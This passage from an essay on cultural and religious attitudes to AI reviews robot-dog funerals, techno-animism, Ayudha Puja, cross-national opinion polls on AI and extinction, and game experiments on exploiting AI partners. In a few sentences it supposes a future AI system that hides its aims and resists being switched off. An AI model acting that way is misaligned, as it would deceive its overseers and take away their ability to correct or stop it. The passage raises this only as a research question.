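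White and Katsuno conclude that these people enjoy treating a robot as alive while knowing that it is a machine, an attitude that is neither firm belief nor mere pretence. They get better at it with practice. The industry encourages this. Sony's engineers set out to create a "sense of life", and rewrote two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics so that AIBO would love its owners but sometimes say nasty things back to them. Norimatsu thinks the publicity from the funerals helped persuade Sony to release a new model in 2018.

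The people in this study were unusual. White and Katsuno call the services an "admittedly marginal" scene, and most of the people they quote are priests, engineers or enthusiasts. White's later research on LOVOT, a furry robot on wheels that seeks affection, also involved unusual people. *The Future of LOVOT* describes a fan named Aya who longed for a future in which people and robots live together, but White met her at an event for LOVOT fans.

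### How a machine comes to seem alive

Akinori Kubo (2010), in *Technology as Mediation*, studied the engineers who made AIBO and the people who lived with it. At a meeting of owners, an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, looked around and pushed its head through it. Sony's developers would have blamed a sensor that failed to detect the paper. The owner, who ran to free it while the others laughed and worried, attributed it to the robot's reckless personality. Another AIBO ignored certain people's commands, probably because of the pitch of their voices, and seemed to dislike them. The owners didn't say that AIBO had life, *inochi*, but they found its existence enigmatic. Kubo argues that this came from a robot moving around among people and things, and rejects the explanation that Japanese culture sees everything as animate.

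In *Robot Companions*, Fabio Gygi (2018) argues more broadly from this case that people animate particular objects in particular settings, using techniques that an observer can describe. Priests bring a statue of the Buddha to life with an "eye-opening" ceremony, and some sculptors mixed a dead abbot's ashes into the lacquer of his statue. Even then, nobody expects the statue to move. According to one story, a statue of the Buddha Amida stepped down from its altar in 1082 and told a priest called Eikan that he was slow. Eikan stopped in astonishment, which suggests that he was not used to objects being alive.

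Gygi distinguishes two ways an object can seem alive, neither of them unique to Japan. A skilled swordsman or calligrapher feels the sword or brush as part of his own body, so it seems to share his life. An object can also seem to have a will of its own when it fails to do what its user wants, like a car that breaks down on a cold morning. AIBO's fans took its disobedience as a sign of individuality.

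Some people like robots precisely because they think there is nobody inside. A disabled visitor to an exhibition wept with joy when the android ASUNA looked at them steadily, because they knew it was not hiding any judgment. A Japanese friend who saw a dance performance in London with Gygi preferred the little robots to the human dancers because robots have no ego. A belief in spirits does not easily explain these friendly reactions.

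Gygi especially criticizes how scholars have used the evidence. Jensen and Blok cite a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery as an example of Shinto techno-animism, although the original magazine article called it a "Buddhist Monk Machine". Ben Hills (1993), who interviewed the chapel's curator for *The Sydney Morning Herald*, found that the robot could perform the rites of seven Buddhist sects, Shinto and two Christian faiths. The curator said that it never forgot an anniversary and cost the customer nothing, and that he had sold 200 grave sites since October. Gygi calls techno-animism a belief about what other people believe. He adds that historians know very little about early Shinto, and that its image as a gentle nature religion owes much to Japanese intellectuals writing between the 1970s and the 1990s.

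### Robots and the nation

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has appeared on both sides of this dispute. Gygi criticises her for writing in 2010 that robots are "living things within the Shinto universe". But her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018) is also the fullest account of the politics behind Japan's friendly robots. It examines Innovation 25, a plan Shinzo Abe's government promoted from 2007. Household robots were to look after children and old people, which would make marriage and motherhood more attractive to women and so stabilise the family. Robertson thinks "Renovation 25" would have been a better name, because the plan used new machines to restore the patriarchal extended family. She also found that roboticists, mostly men, gave their robots stereotyped male and female roles without much thought.

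In Robertson's best-known example, the city of Nanto gave Paro, a robot seal, a family registration document that named its inventor as its father. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades can't have such a registration unless they become citizens. Kureha also reports that when Robertson raised the subject of women's work, some roboticists cut her off by calling her question a Western way of thinking. Their appeal to a contrast between Japan and the West ended discussion of an awkward subject.

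Gygi also links the robots to immigration. Abe pledged 2.39 billion yen, about $21 million, for robots that could do the work of nurses, many of whom came from the Philippines. The story that the Japanese have always lived happily with non-humans makes this policy choice look like tradition. Owners' affection for their robots may still be sincere, since people can come to love something that a ministry or a company promoted for its own reasons.

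Kureha tests techno-animism as a set of three claims. The first is that the Japanese have a distinctive attitude to artefacts, both animist and friendly. He separates animism from friendliness because a person who shouts at a television and hits it is treating it as alive without being kind to it. In Japanese folklore, tools that acquire a spirit after long use may curse their owners. He finds some survey evidence that Japanese people are more willing to say that objects have spirits, but none that they are especially friendly to robots.

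The second claim is that this attitude comes from an old harmony with nature. Kureha replies that the harmony is largely a myth. People in Japan felled so many trees that timber ran short twice before industrialisation. The forests recovered after the second shortage because the shogunate and the villages restricted felling and planted trees. Memorial rites for whales, also often cited as evidence of harmony, came more from fear of the animals than from tenderness towards them.

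The third claim is that animism will help people live well with robots. Kureha finds little evidence either way, but he worries that praising animism would draw attention away from problems such as those Robertson describes. A company could also exploit customers' attachment to their robots by telling them that the robots needed something expensive. Kureha's history is more convincing as an attack on national pride than as an account of individual owners, since some of them may have learned from a grandmother to thank a worn-out needle.

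### Telling religion from marketing

Religion, marketing and national self-image could all contribute to the same funeral, but each would have different effects elsewhere. If religion is the main cause, people who take part in Shinto or Buddhist practice should treat robots with more care than their less observant neighbours of the same age and income. They should also extend this care to objects not designed to be lovable, such as a welding arm or an office printer. If marketing is the main cause, attachment should be strongest for robots with big eyes and unpredictable habits, and should appear in any country where companies sell them.

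Some evidence supports the second pattern. In the United States, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 military bomb-disposal specialists, who described naming their robots and feeling sad or angry when one was destroyed. Danger and teamwork seem to have been enough to create this attachment, without Shinto or a sales campaign. Religion more plausibly explains the form of the Japanese response. In a country without needle funerals, there would probably have been no sutra service for 109 robot dogs, even if their owners had grieved as much.

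National self-image would show up mainly in what people say. Someone influenced by it might tell a foreign visitor that the Japanese see spirits in everything, but still throw away a broken toaster. Ōi's prayer describes its sensibility as "particular to Japanese", and White and Katsuno think he took some satisfaction in saying so. A researcher could measure this effect by comparing what owners tell foreigners, what they tell one another, and what they do when their robots break.

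### Ayudha Puja and the engineers of Bangalore

In India, people worship machines every year at Ayudha Puja, the "worship of tools", which falls near the end of the autumn festival of Navaratri and is most popular in the south. They clean whatever they work with, mark it with sandalwood paste, turmeric and vermilion, and hang flowers on it. The custom once centred on the weapons of kings, and now includes lathes, buses and laptops. Drivers often crush lemons under their wheels to ward off accidents. In October 2019, the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, performed a similar rite in France for India's first Rafale fighter jet, with lemons under its tyres.

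Some worshippers at Ayudha Puja say that they are honouring a goddess present in the tool, while others say that they are giving thanks for their living or asking for a safe year. None of these explanations requires the machine to be a person. A spanner receives the same flowers as a computer, although it does nothing to seem alive, so the ritual depends much less on the machine's design than the AIBO services do. The lemons suggest that people can revere a machine while remembering that it might kill them.

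Geraci later did the fieldwork he had called for, among scientists and engineers in Bangalore. In *Temples of Modernity* (2018), he reports that religious images and rituals, including Ayudha Puja, remained part of life in elite scientific institutions. He also argues that Indian nationalists had combined religion with science and technology since before independence. The title recalls Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, who called large dams the temples of modern India. As in Japan, it is therefore unclear how much of the harmony between religion and machines comes from devotion and how much from national pride.

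Geraci describes transhumanist ideas, including the singularity, as only beginning to enter Indian thinking about technology, where hopes for national development were much better established. His *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares India with the United States and traces how the apocalyptic story about AI spreads from the United States to India. He thinks Indian traditions could also change that story.

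Geraci's fieldwork does not show that Hindu cosmology, with its immensely long ages, keeps Indian engineers from believing in a sudden end. Showing that would require engineers who knew the argument for a singularity and rejected it for religious reasons, not engineers who had never thought about it. The fieldwork also predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it is a poor guide to what engineers in Bangalore expect now.

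### From everyday machines to superintelligence

The machines in all these studies were under their owners' control. A-FUN's technicians took the robot dogs apart after the prayers, and Indian mechanics go back to using their lathes after the festival. These machines also had bodies that people could garland or bury, which a superintelligence might not have. White and Katsuno asked people whether robots, guitars and needles have spirits. They did not ask what anyone would do about a system that hid its aims and resisted being switched off, and a person's answer to the first question doesn't predict their answer to the second.

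Ōi's example shows that affection for machines can coexist with alarm about technology. The prayer he reads over the robot dogs lists inventions, including dynamite and radium, that seemed beneficial and later caused suffering. He says technology has no direction of its own, but if people choose the wrong one, "humanity will fall into crisis". A foreign observer who saw only the incense and the smiling owners might have thought he had no fear of machines.

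Attachment could also matter by making people reluctant to switch off a system they have come to love. That danger would arise wherever companies sold such systems, and fieldworkers could study it now among people who use AI companions. To learn whether animism affects how governments judge the risk of losing control of AI, they would have to spend time with the officials and engineers in Tokyo and Delhi who make those judgments.

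## Opinion surveys: who worries about AI, and about what

Fieldworkers can watch a few dozen robot owners closely, but comparing how much countries worry about AI requires surveys. Reports of the results often mix up three questions: whether AI makes people nervous, whether they expect it to do more good than harm, and whether they think it could escape human control or cause extinction. Someone can fear for their job, expect AI to cure diseases and never have thought about extinction.

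### Nervousness and expected benefit

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries, not including China, how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 Americans.

| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally concerned and excited | Mainly excited | Have heard a lot about AI |
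|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 18% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 12% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% |
| Turkey | 26% | 35% | 19% | 19% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 17% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% |

About a quarter of Indian respondents did not say how they felt about AI, which partly explains India's low figure for concern.

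No religious explanation fits these figures well. Kenya, which is mostly Christian, differs from Japan by only three points, when it should be far more concerned if Christian teaching made people afraid of AI. Italy (50 per cent), Brazil (48) and Greece (47) fit the Christian explanation better, but Germany (29) and Sweden (31) are close to Japan. Muslim-majority Turkey and Indonesia both fall below the median of 34 per cent, which is evidence against a fear of AI shared across the Abrahamic religions. A tendency among English-speaking countries would explain the results for the United States, Australia and Canada, but not for Italy or Brazil. The figures are only indirect evidence about fear of catastrophe, because people who worry about AI in daily life may be thinking of fraud or unemployment.

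Concern about AI can vary more between age groups within a country than between countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that 59 per cent of people aged 50 and over in Greece were mainly concerned, against 18 per cent of those under 35. The two groups differ by 41 points even though young Greeks grew up with much the same religious heritage as their grandparents, while the United States and South Korea differ by 34 points.

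The research company Ipsos instead asks people whether they agree with separate statements, such as that AI products make them nervous or that the products have more benefits than drawbacks, so the same person can agree with both. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results for 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Overall, 52 per cent were nervous and 59 per cent saw more benefits than drawbacks. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in either country were nervous. In 2022, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. The Chinese figure had risen by nine points by 2025.

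Indonesians appear to be among the world's most enthusiastic people about AI in the Ipsos poll, but in Pew's, taken at about the same time, more than twice as many were mainly concerned as mainly excited. The question format explains some of the difference, since Pew made people weigh concern against excitement and half of Indonesians chose neither side. The samples also differ, because Ipsos recruits people online, while Pew interviewed Indonesians face to face and so reached many who rarely use the internet.

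*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, has the same problem. It surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than 80 per cent of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. But in Pew's poll only 17 per cent of Nigerians had heard a lot about AI. As Stanford HAI points out, the Nigerians in the online survey were unusually urban and well educated. They may resemble the officials who negotiate over AI more than a representative sample would, but their answers don't represent the views of Nigerians as a whole.

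Gillespie and colleagues also found that 83 per cent of people worldwide expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation.

### Extinction and loss of control

Fewer polls ask about catastrophe. In one from June 2026, the British firm Public First surveyed 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and the United States, but not China or South Korea. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control was among the most common fears, alongside unemployment and misuse, and that many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". It also reports that just over a third of respondents put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead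 of immigration and energy security. These results combine all 15 countries, so the fear of losing control could be much more common in some than in others.

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI will cause human extinction, and the answers change with the wording. In a 2023 poll by the research company YouGov, 44 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely. The think tank Rethink Priorities got lower figures when it asked about the next 10 or 50 years. YouGov also changed its questionnaire to ask about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. It stopped asking first about a proposal to pause AI development, because that question might have made people more fearful.

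Believing in the danger also does not make people demand action. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named it as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A government whose public fears AI could therefore still feel little pressure to negotiate an international agreement.

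The most detailed answers from China come from students. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, many of whom will go on to influential careers. Eighty per cent thought AI would do more good than harm. Sixty-four per cent disagreed that it could eventually threaten the human race, and only 17 per cent agreed, far below YouGov's American figure. However, students at two elite universities are a poor match for a national sample of adults.

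On other questions, the students were at least as worried as Americans. Asked to rank the likely causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them almost the same question. But among seven dangers of AI, the students ranked existential risk third, behind surveillance and misinformation. They also worried more than American adults about AI's effect on their daily lives. Forty-nine per cent of the students worried little or not at all, compared with 72 per cent of American adults.

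The students' doubts about AI's capabilities could partly explain their calm. Half of them expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day, and a third did not. Song reported similar doubts among Chinese philosophers. Two years of rapid progress since the survey may have changed many of the students' minds.

Although the students were optimistic about AI, 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate it, and 61 per cent disagreed that it would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Fewer supported a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems, with 35 per cent in favour and 43 per cent against, whereas more than half of Americans had supported one in 2023. If the students meant what they said, people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI may still want an agreement.

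Psychologists have also asked Americans and Chinese people the same questions about human extinction, without separating AI from other causes. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) expected the Chinese participants to give lower estimates, partly because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology.

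| | United States, July 2022 | China, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 185 | 143 |
| Extinction would be bad | 69% | 70% |
| Extinction would be good | 7% | 9% |
| Median estimate of its probability within about a century | 5% | 15% |
| Median probability at which preventing it should be the top priority | 30% | 40% |

The Chinese estimate was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real gap in either direction. They also had to exclude 59 of the 202 people they recruited in China for failing an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 Americans. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese people are generally serene about the end of humanity, and they offer no sign that a heritage of Buddhist and Daoist ideas about change leads people to regard extinction as harmless.

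### AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the first large survey to compare AI researchers' views by region. They asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 30 years among those who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years among those who took it in North America. This difference was about timing, and the survey did not establish whether it came from culture, training or the sort of person who moves abroad to do research.

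In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their median forecast for when machines would outperform people at everything was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Because these forecasts change so quickly, the 2016 regional gap is now mainly of historical interest.

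Zeng Yi, whose warnings about superintelligence are discussed above, surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields through his Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. Corvino and Li report that 76 per cent thought "strong AI", a term covering everything from human-level AI to superintelligence, was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. In another of the centre's Chinese surveys, only 27 per cent supported pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while 91 per cent wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models used in public services. These results resemble the students' combination of confidence in the technology and support for regulation.

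More recent work has compared experts with the public. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks both groups to forecast particular milestones. Where they disagreed about AI's capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time, according to Stanford HAI. In a 2024 Pew survey of experts based in the United States, 73 per cent expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of American adults. Given this 50-point gap between two groups in the same country, a negotiator's profession may predict their view of AI better than their nationality does.

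### Beliefs about the end of the world

A ranking of the likely causes of extinction shows only part of what people believe about the end of the world. Matthew Billet, Ara Norenzayan and colleagues at the University of British Columbia asked about these beliefs in more detail, and then compared the answers with people's reactions to present dangers. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes the scale they developed in six pilot studies. It measures five beliefs:

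- how soon the end will come
- how far humans will cause it
- how far God or another supernatural power will cause it
- how much influence the person has over it
- whether it will be good or bad.

The main study covered 1,409 American adults, who were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims or nonreligious. After completing the scale, each person read about one of five kinds of global risk, picked at random. One kind was technological risk, which included unregulated AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much harm from it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

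Nearly a third of respondents expected the world to end in their lifetime. Evangelicals and Muslims were especially likely to think that God would end it and that something better would follow. Nonreligious people thought the end was further away and saw nothing good in it. But most people in every group thought that humans would play a part in it.

People who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, judged the risks more severe and supported stronger action. Those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support prevention. These patterns remained after the researchers accounted for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism, neuroticism and belief in conspiracies. The researchers were puzzled that people who expected the end to be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action against it.

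This is fairly good evidence for part of the second link in the chain, that worldviews influence how people perceive risk. It fits less well with the story of a Christian West that fears AI and a calm East. American Muslims and evangelicals resembled each other more than they resembled nonreligious Americans, and the most traditional belief, that God will end the world, was associated with less support for prevention. Studies of religion and climate change have also had mixed results. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* cites research on young American evangelicals who saw the apocalypse more as a chance for renewal than as destruction.

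Billet thinks such differences could make it harder for countries to coordinate (UCI School of Social Ecology, *Apocalypse now?*), but his team has yet to test this. It measured reactions to global risks only in the United States (UBC Psychology, *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*), and only about a fifth of the participants read about technology. The sample had no groups of Hindus or Buddhists, so it can't show whether a belief in cyclical time has any effect. The study was also observational, so it can't rule out that anxiety about the world's problems led people to believe the end was near, rather than the reverse.

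### China, Japan and South Korea

Old traditions don't determine what people think about AI. China, Japan and South Korea all inherited Confucian ethics, Mahayana Buddhism and a learned culture based on the Chinese classics, but their people differ in their attitudes to AI. In the Ipsos survey, which covered all three countries, Indonesia, which is mostly Muslim, joined China at the top for excitement. In Pew's poll, the Japanese were nearly twice as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned. Christianity can't explain Japan's greater concern, since more than a quarter of South Koreans were Christian at the 2015 census, compared with about one per cent of Japanese.

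Economic experience fits the pattern better. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that excitement about AI seems to be linked to how people see the economic outlook. Chinese incomes have multiplied within one working life, and for most people new technology arrived as their incomes rose. South Korea had its own rapid growth a generation earlier, while Japanese wages have hardly risen since the 1990s. Chinese workers were also among the most likely to say that their organisation supported the use of AI, while those in Japan and South Korea reported some of the lowest support for learning about it. Gillespie and colleagues found that differences between countries persisted when they allowed for age and education, but growth, employers and government policy could also be causes, as well as culture.

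Exposure to AI explains differences in national attitudes less well than it first appears to. Poushter and colleagues found that South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were twice as likely to be mainly excited as those who had heard a little (39 per cent against 19). Yet South Korea is more excited about AI than Japan, even though only 21 per cent of South Koreans had heard a lot about it, compared with 53 per cent of Japanese. Across the 25 countries in Pew's poll, concern rises slightly with awareness, with a correlation of about 0.36. Within a country, the people who know most about AI tend to be young and well educated, which may be why they like it.

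Trust in government predicts concern about AI somewhat better. Poushter and colleagues found that in India, 89 per cent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 19 per cent were mainly concerned about it, whereas in Greece 22 per cent trusted their country and 47 per cent were mainly concerned. Trust could reduce concern, but people who like AI may also be readier to trust those in charge of it. Trust can also follow party politics. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54 per cent of Republicans and their supporters trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent on the Democratic side, a gap that cosmology seems unlikely to explain.

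The effect of news coverage is hard to separate from that of other changes happening at the same time, but the speed of some shifts in opinion suggests that coverage matters. The share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country Ipsos surveyed. Hindu teaching about the ages of the world did not change in that year, so it is unlikely to explain the rise. AI products reached more people, and stories about layoffs, fraud and faked videos may well have done so too.

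Chinese respondents may also hide their worries, since AI is a national priority of a government that punishes some kinds of criticism. Corvino and Li promised their students anonymity but needed their WeChat IDs to pay them, and the strong support they found for regulation and cooperation matched official policy. Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They show half the participants a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to reveal their answer to it. Political scientists used this method in China in a study published in 2024 and found support for the Communist Party more than 20 points lower than when they asked directly. If enthusiasm for AI were inflated by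 as much, about two-thirds of Chinese respondents would still see more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans in 2022.

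## Controlled experiments: does culture change responses to machines and to warnings?

Pollsters record what people say about AI in general. Experimenters can observe how people act when treating a machine badly earns them money, or randomly assign people to see different warnings and compare their reactions. But they can't randomly assign people a culture, so a difference between two countries could be caused by something other than culture.

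### Exploiting a cooperative machine

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played one game once, for real money, with either another person or an AI agent. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had.

In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, which gives each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Taking the 100 points exploits a partner who has already taken a risk. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more by defecting. The researchers made the AI agent cooperate as often as people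 in the same role had, and told participants that its developers wanted it to care about outcomes much as humans do.

| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

Americans exploited the AI far more often than they exploited people. Distrust doesn't explain this, since 83 per cent of American second players had expected the AI to cooperate. Participants who exploited their partner then rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a person. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a person.

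The Trust game gives fairly good evidence of a difference between Japan and the United States. The odds that a Japanese second player would cooperate with the AI were 2.5 times the American odds. The Prisoner's Dilemma results point the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract describes exploitation of machines as "absent in Japan", which is more than the data can support. Taken together, Japanese second players in the Trust game and Japanese players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who expected their partner to cooperate did so 61 per cent of the time with an AI and 69 per cent of the time with a person. If that gap is real, the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. A safer conclusion is that the Japanese participants exploited machines less than the Americans did.

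Karpus and colleagues mention animism as a reason to expect a difference, but they did not ask participants whether they believed objects have spirits. They asked how religious participants were and found no systematic link with cooperation. By "culture" they mean only country of residence. They also suggest that Japanese participants may have worried more about their reputation, or imagined that a human would benefit from the AI's winnings, although no human did. They cite research in China in which people found it more acceptable to mistreat a driverless car than a car with a driver. This resembles the American pattern and counts against the idea of a single East Asian attitude.

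Other researchers have found the same readiness to exploit machines in Britain, so the American result has some independent support. The Japanese data come from the summer of 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and a repeat today might produce a different result.

People in Japan may also attribute more feelings to robots than Americans do, without judging robots differently. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, a 2021 study by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, found that people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, according to Karpus and colleagues. The study also tested reactions to a moral dilemma. Earlier American participants had blamed a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one person to save several, and the study found parallel judgments of blame in the two countries.

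Like the robot dogs, the AI agents in these games had little power, so guilt about cheating one doesn't show how people would regard a system that nobody could switch off.

### What people want from AI

An earlier study, *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the question of control. It started from a theory in cultural psychology that European Americans tend to see themselves as independent individuals who act on their surroundings, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and influenced by them. The researchers expected African Americans to combine the two views.

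In a pilot study, 373 people chose among seven pictures of arrows of different sizes between a person and the environment. Chinese participants were more likely to want the environment to influence the person. In the main study, another 348 people each read about one of six future products, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered species, and described their ideal version.

| Average answer | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation explained by group |
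|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of feeling connected to it (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for an AI that can influence people (1 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The last row combines nine choices between two descriptions. About three-quarters of the Chinese participants preferred an AI with autonomy to one with little, compared with 28 per cent of European Americans. Just over half wanted the AI to interact with people on its own terms, compared with a fifth of European Americans.

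The groups differed least on control, and the Chinese average of 3.72 is still well above the middle of the scale, so these answers are weak evidence that Chinese people would mind less if AI escaped human control. The products were also all helpful, and a person can want a household assistant that acts without being asked and still expect it to stop when told. Among African Americans, 48 per cent wanted an AI with autonomy, 20 points more than among European Americans, which is another reason not to treat countries as units.

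Ge and colleagues found that the importance people gave to control and connection accounted for a little under half of the gap between Chinese and European American participants in the last row. But those are opinions about AI, close in meaning to the preference they are supposed to explain. The researchers measured the deeper belief, about people and their environment, only in the pilot study, which had different participants, so the study can't show that this belief led anyone to want a more active AI. The Chinese participants were also younger than the others and included more men, although the differences remained when the researchers allowed for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

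Comparisons of this kind have often contradicted one another. A review of 50 studies, which Karpus and colleagues cite, found that people in Japan and Korea saw robots less positively than people in countries such as the United States, Australia and France. Dang and Liu offer a reason for the contradictions in *Robots are friends as well as foes* (2021), an earlier comparison of the United States and China. They argue that attitudes to robots are ambivalent, so the same person can like and dislike them at once. On a single scale from dislike to like, someone with strong hopes and strong fears may choose the same middle answer as someone who doesn't care. Researchers comparing countries should therefore measure hope and fear separately.

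### Testing whether a belief explains the difference

A gap between Japan and the United States says nothing about cosmology by itself, because the countries also differ in their employers, schools, films and laws. To connect the gap to a belief, researchers have to measure the belief and see how much of the gap it accounts for. In the simplest case:

part of the gap due to the belief = *a* × *b*

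Here *a* is the difference between the countries in how strongly people hold the belief, and *b* is how much people's attitude to machines changes with each unit of the belief. If people in both countries hold the belief equally strongly, *a* is zero and the belief can't explain the gap in this way, even if it strongly affects individuals' attitudes.

*Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, not an experiment, of 1,802 participants in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants judged how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot in 13 short scenes. In one, somebody keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods, and in another, somebody yells at a robot about its cooking. Japanese participants disapproved more than American participants did, by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized difference.

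If techno-animism explained this, the Japanese should also have scored higher on animism, but the two countries' averages were almost identical. The survey measured animism with questions about whether things like cars and the ocean have minds, and with statements such as that a handmade object contains part of its maker's soul. In Japan, people with higher animism scores did care more about robots, by 0.19 standard deviations for each standard deviation of animism. In the United States, people with higher scores cared slightly less.

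So *a* is close to zero, and more animism in Japan can't explain the gap. The same belief could still have different consequences in the two countries, perhaps because Japanese people who see souls in handmade things more readily count robots among those things. Ikari and colleagues also left out a set of questions about divinity in nature because it was so close to Shinto. Their result counts against the idea that Japanese people are more animist in general, but it doesn't rule out an influence from Shinto beliefs specifically.

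Anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are the most important beings, is a better explanation. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on it than the Japanese, and Americans who scored higher cared less about robots. Ikari and colleagues call it the main driver of the difference between the countries. But most of the difference must have other sources, because multiplying 0.34 by the American effect of 0.22 gives only about 0.07, roughly a seventh of the gap. With the much weaker Japanese effect of 0.06, the share falls to about 4 per cent.

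Religious belief itself mattered little. Americans who were more religious cared slightly less about robots, while Japanese participants who were more religious cared slightly more. How often people visited a church, temple or shrine made no clear difference. Three-quarters of the Japanese participants said they had no religion.

Many researchers assume the link that Ikari and colleagues tested. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants saw more human qualities in a service robot than Americans did, and the discussion attributes this to animism based on earlier research. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* likewise starts from the hypothesis that Korea and Japan are more animist than Germany and the United States. Ikari and colleagues' data give reason to doubt that hypothesis,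 at least for Japan and the United States.

The evidence is better for anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human. Psychologists asked adults in China, Japan and the United States how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot or with a stranger. Chinese participants expected to prefer the chatbot, while Americans expected to prefer the stranger. A tendency to see technology as humanlike accounted for part of the difference between Americans and both East Asian groups. But the psychologists measured everything at one time, and using companion chatbots may itself have led people to see them as human. There is less evidence from outside East Asia. *Imagining Others’ Minds*, an article about children's role play, cites a study in which adults in India and China anthropomorphised more than Americans.

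Even if it were well established that cultures differ in how much they anthropomorphize machines, the consequences for AI risk would be uncertain. A person who believes a machine has a mind might trust it as a companion or fear it as a rival. Zhao Tingyang fears superintelligence because he thinks a machine could become conscious.

### Changing the warning

Experiments on warnings have mostly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, rather than whether culture changes how people respond. Jecker and colleagues think it does distract them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society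 or emphasised its benefits.

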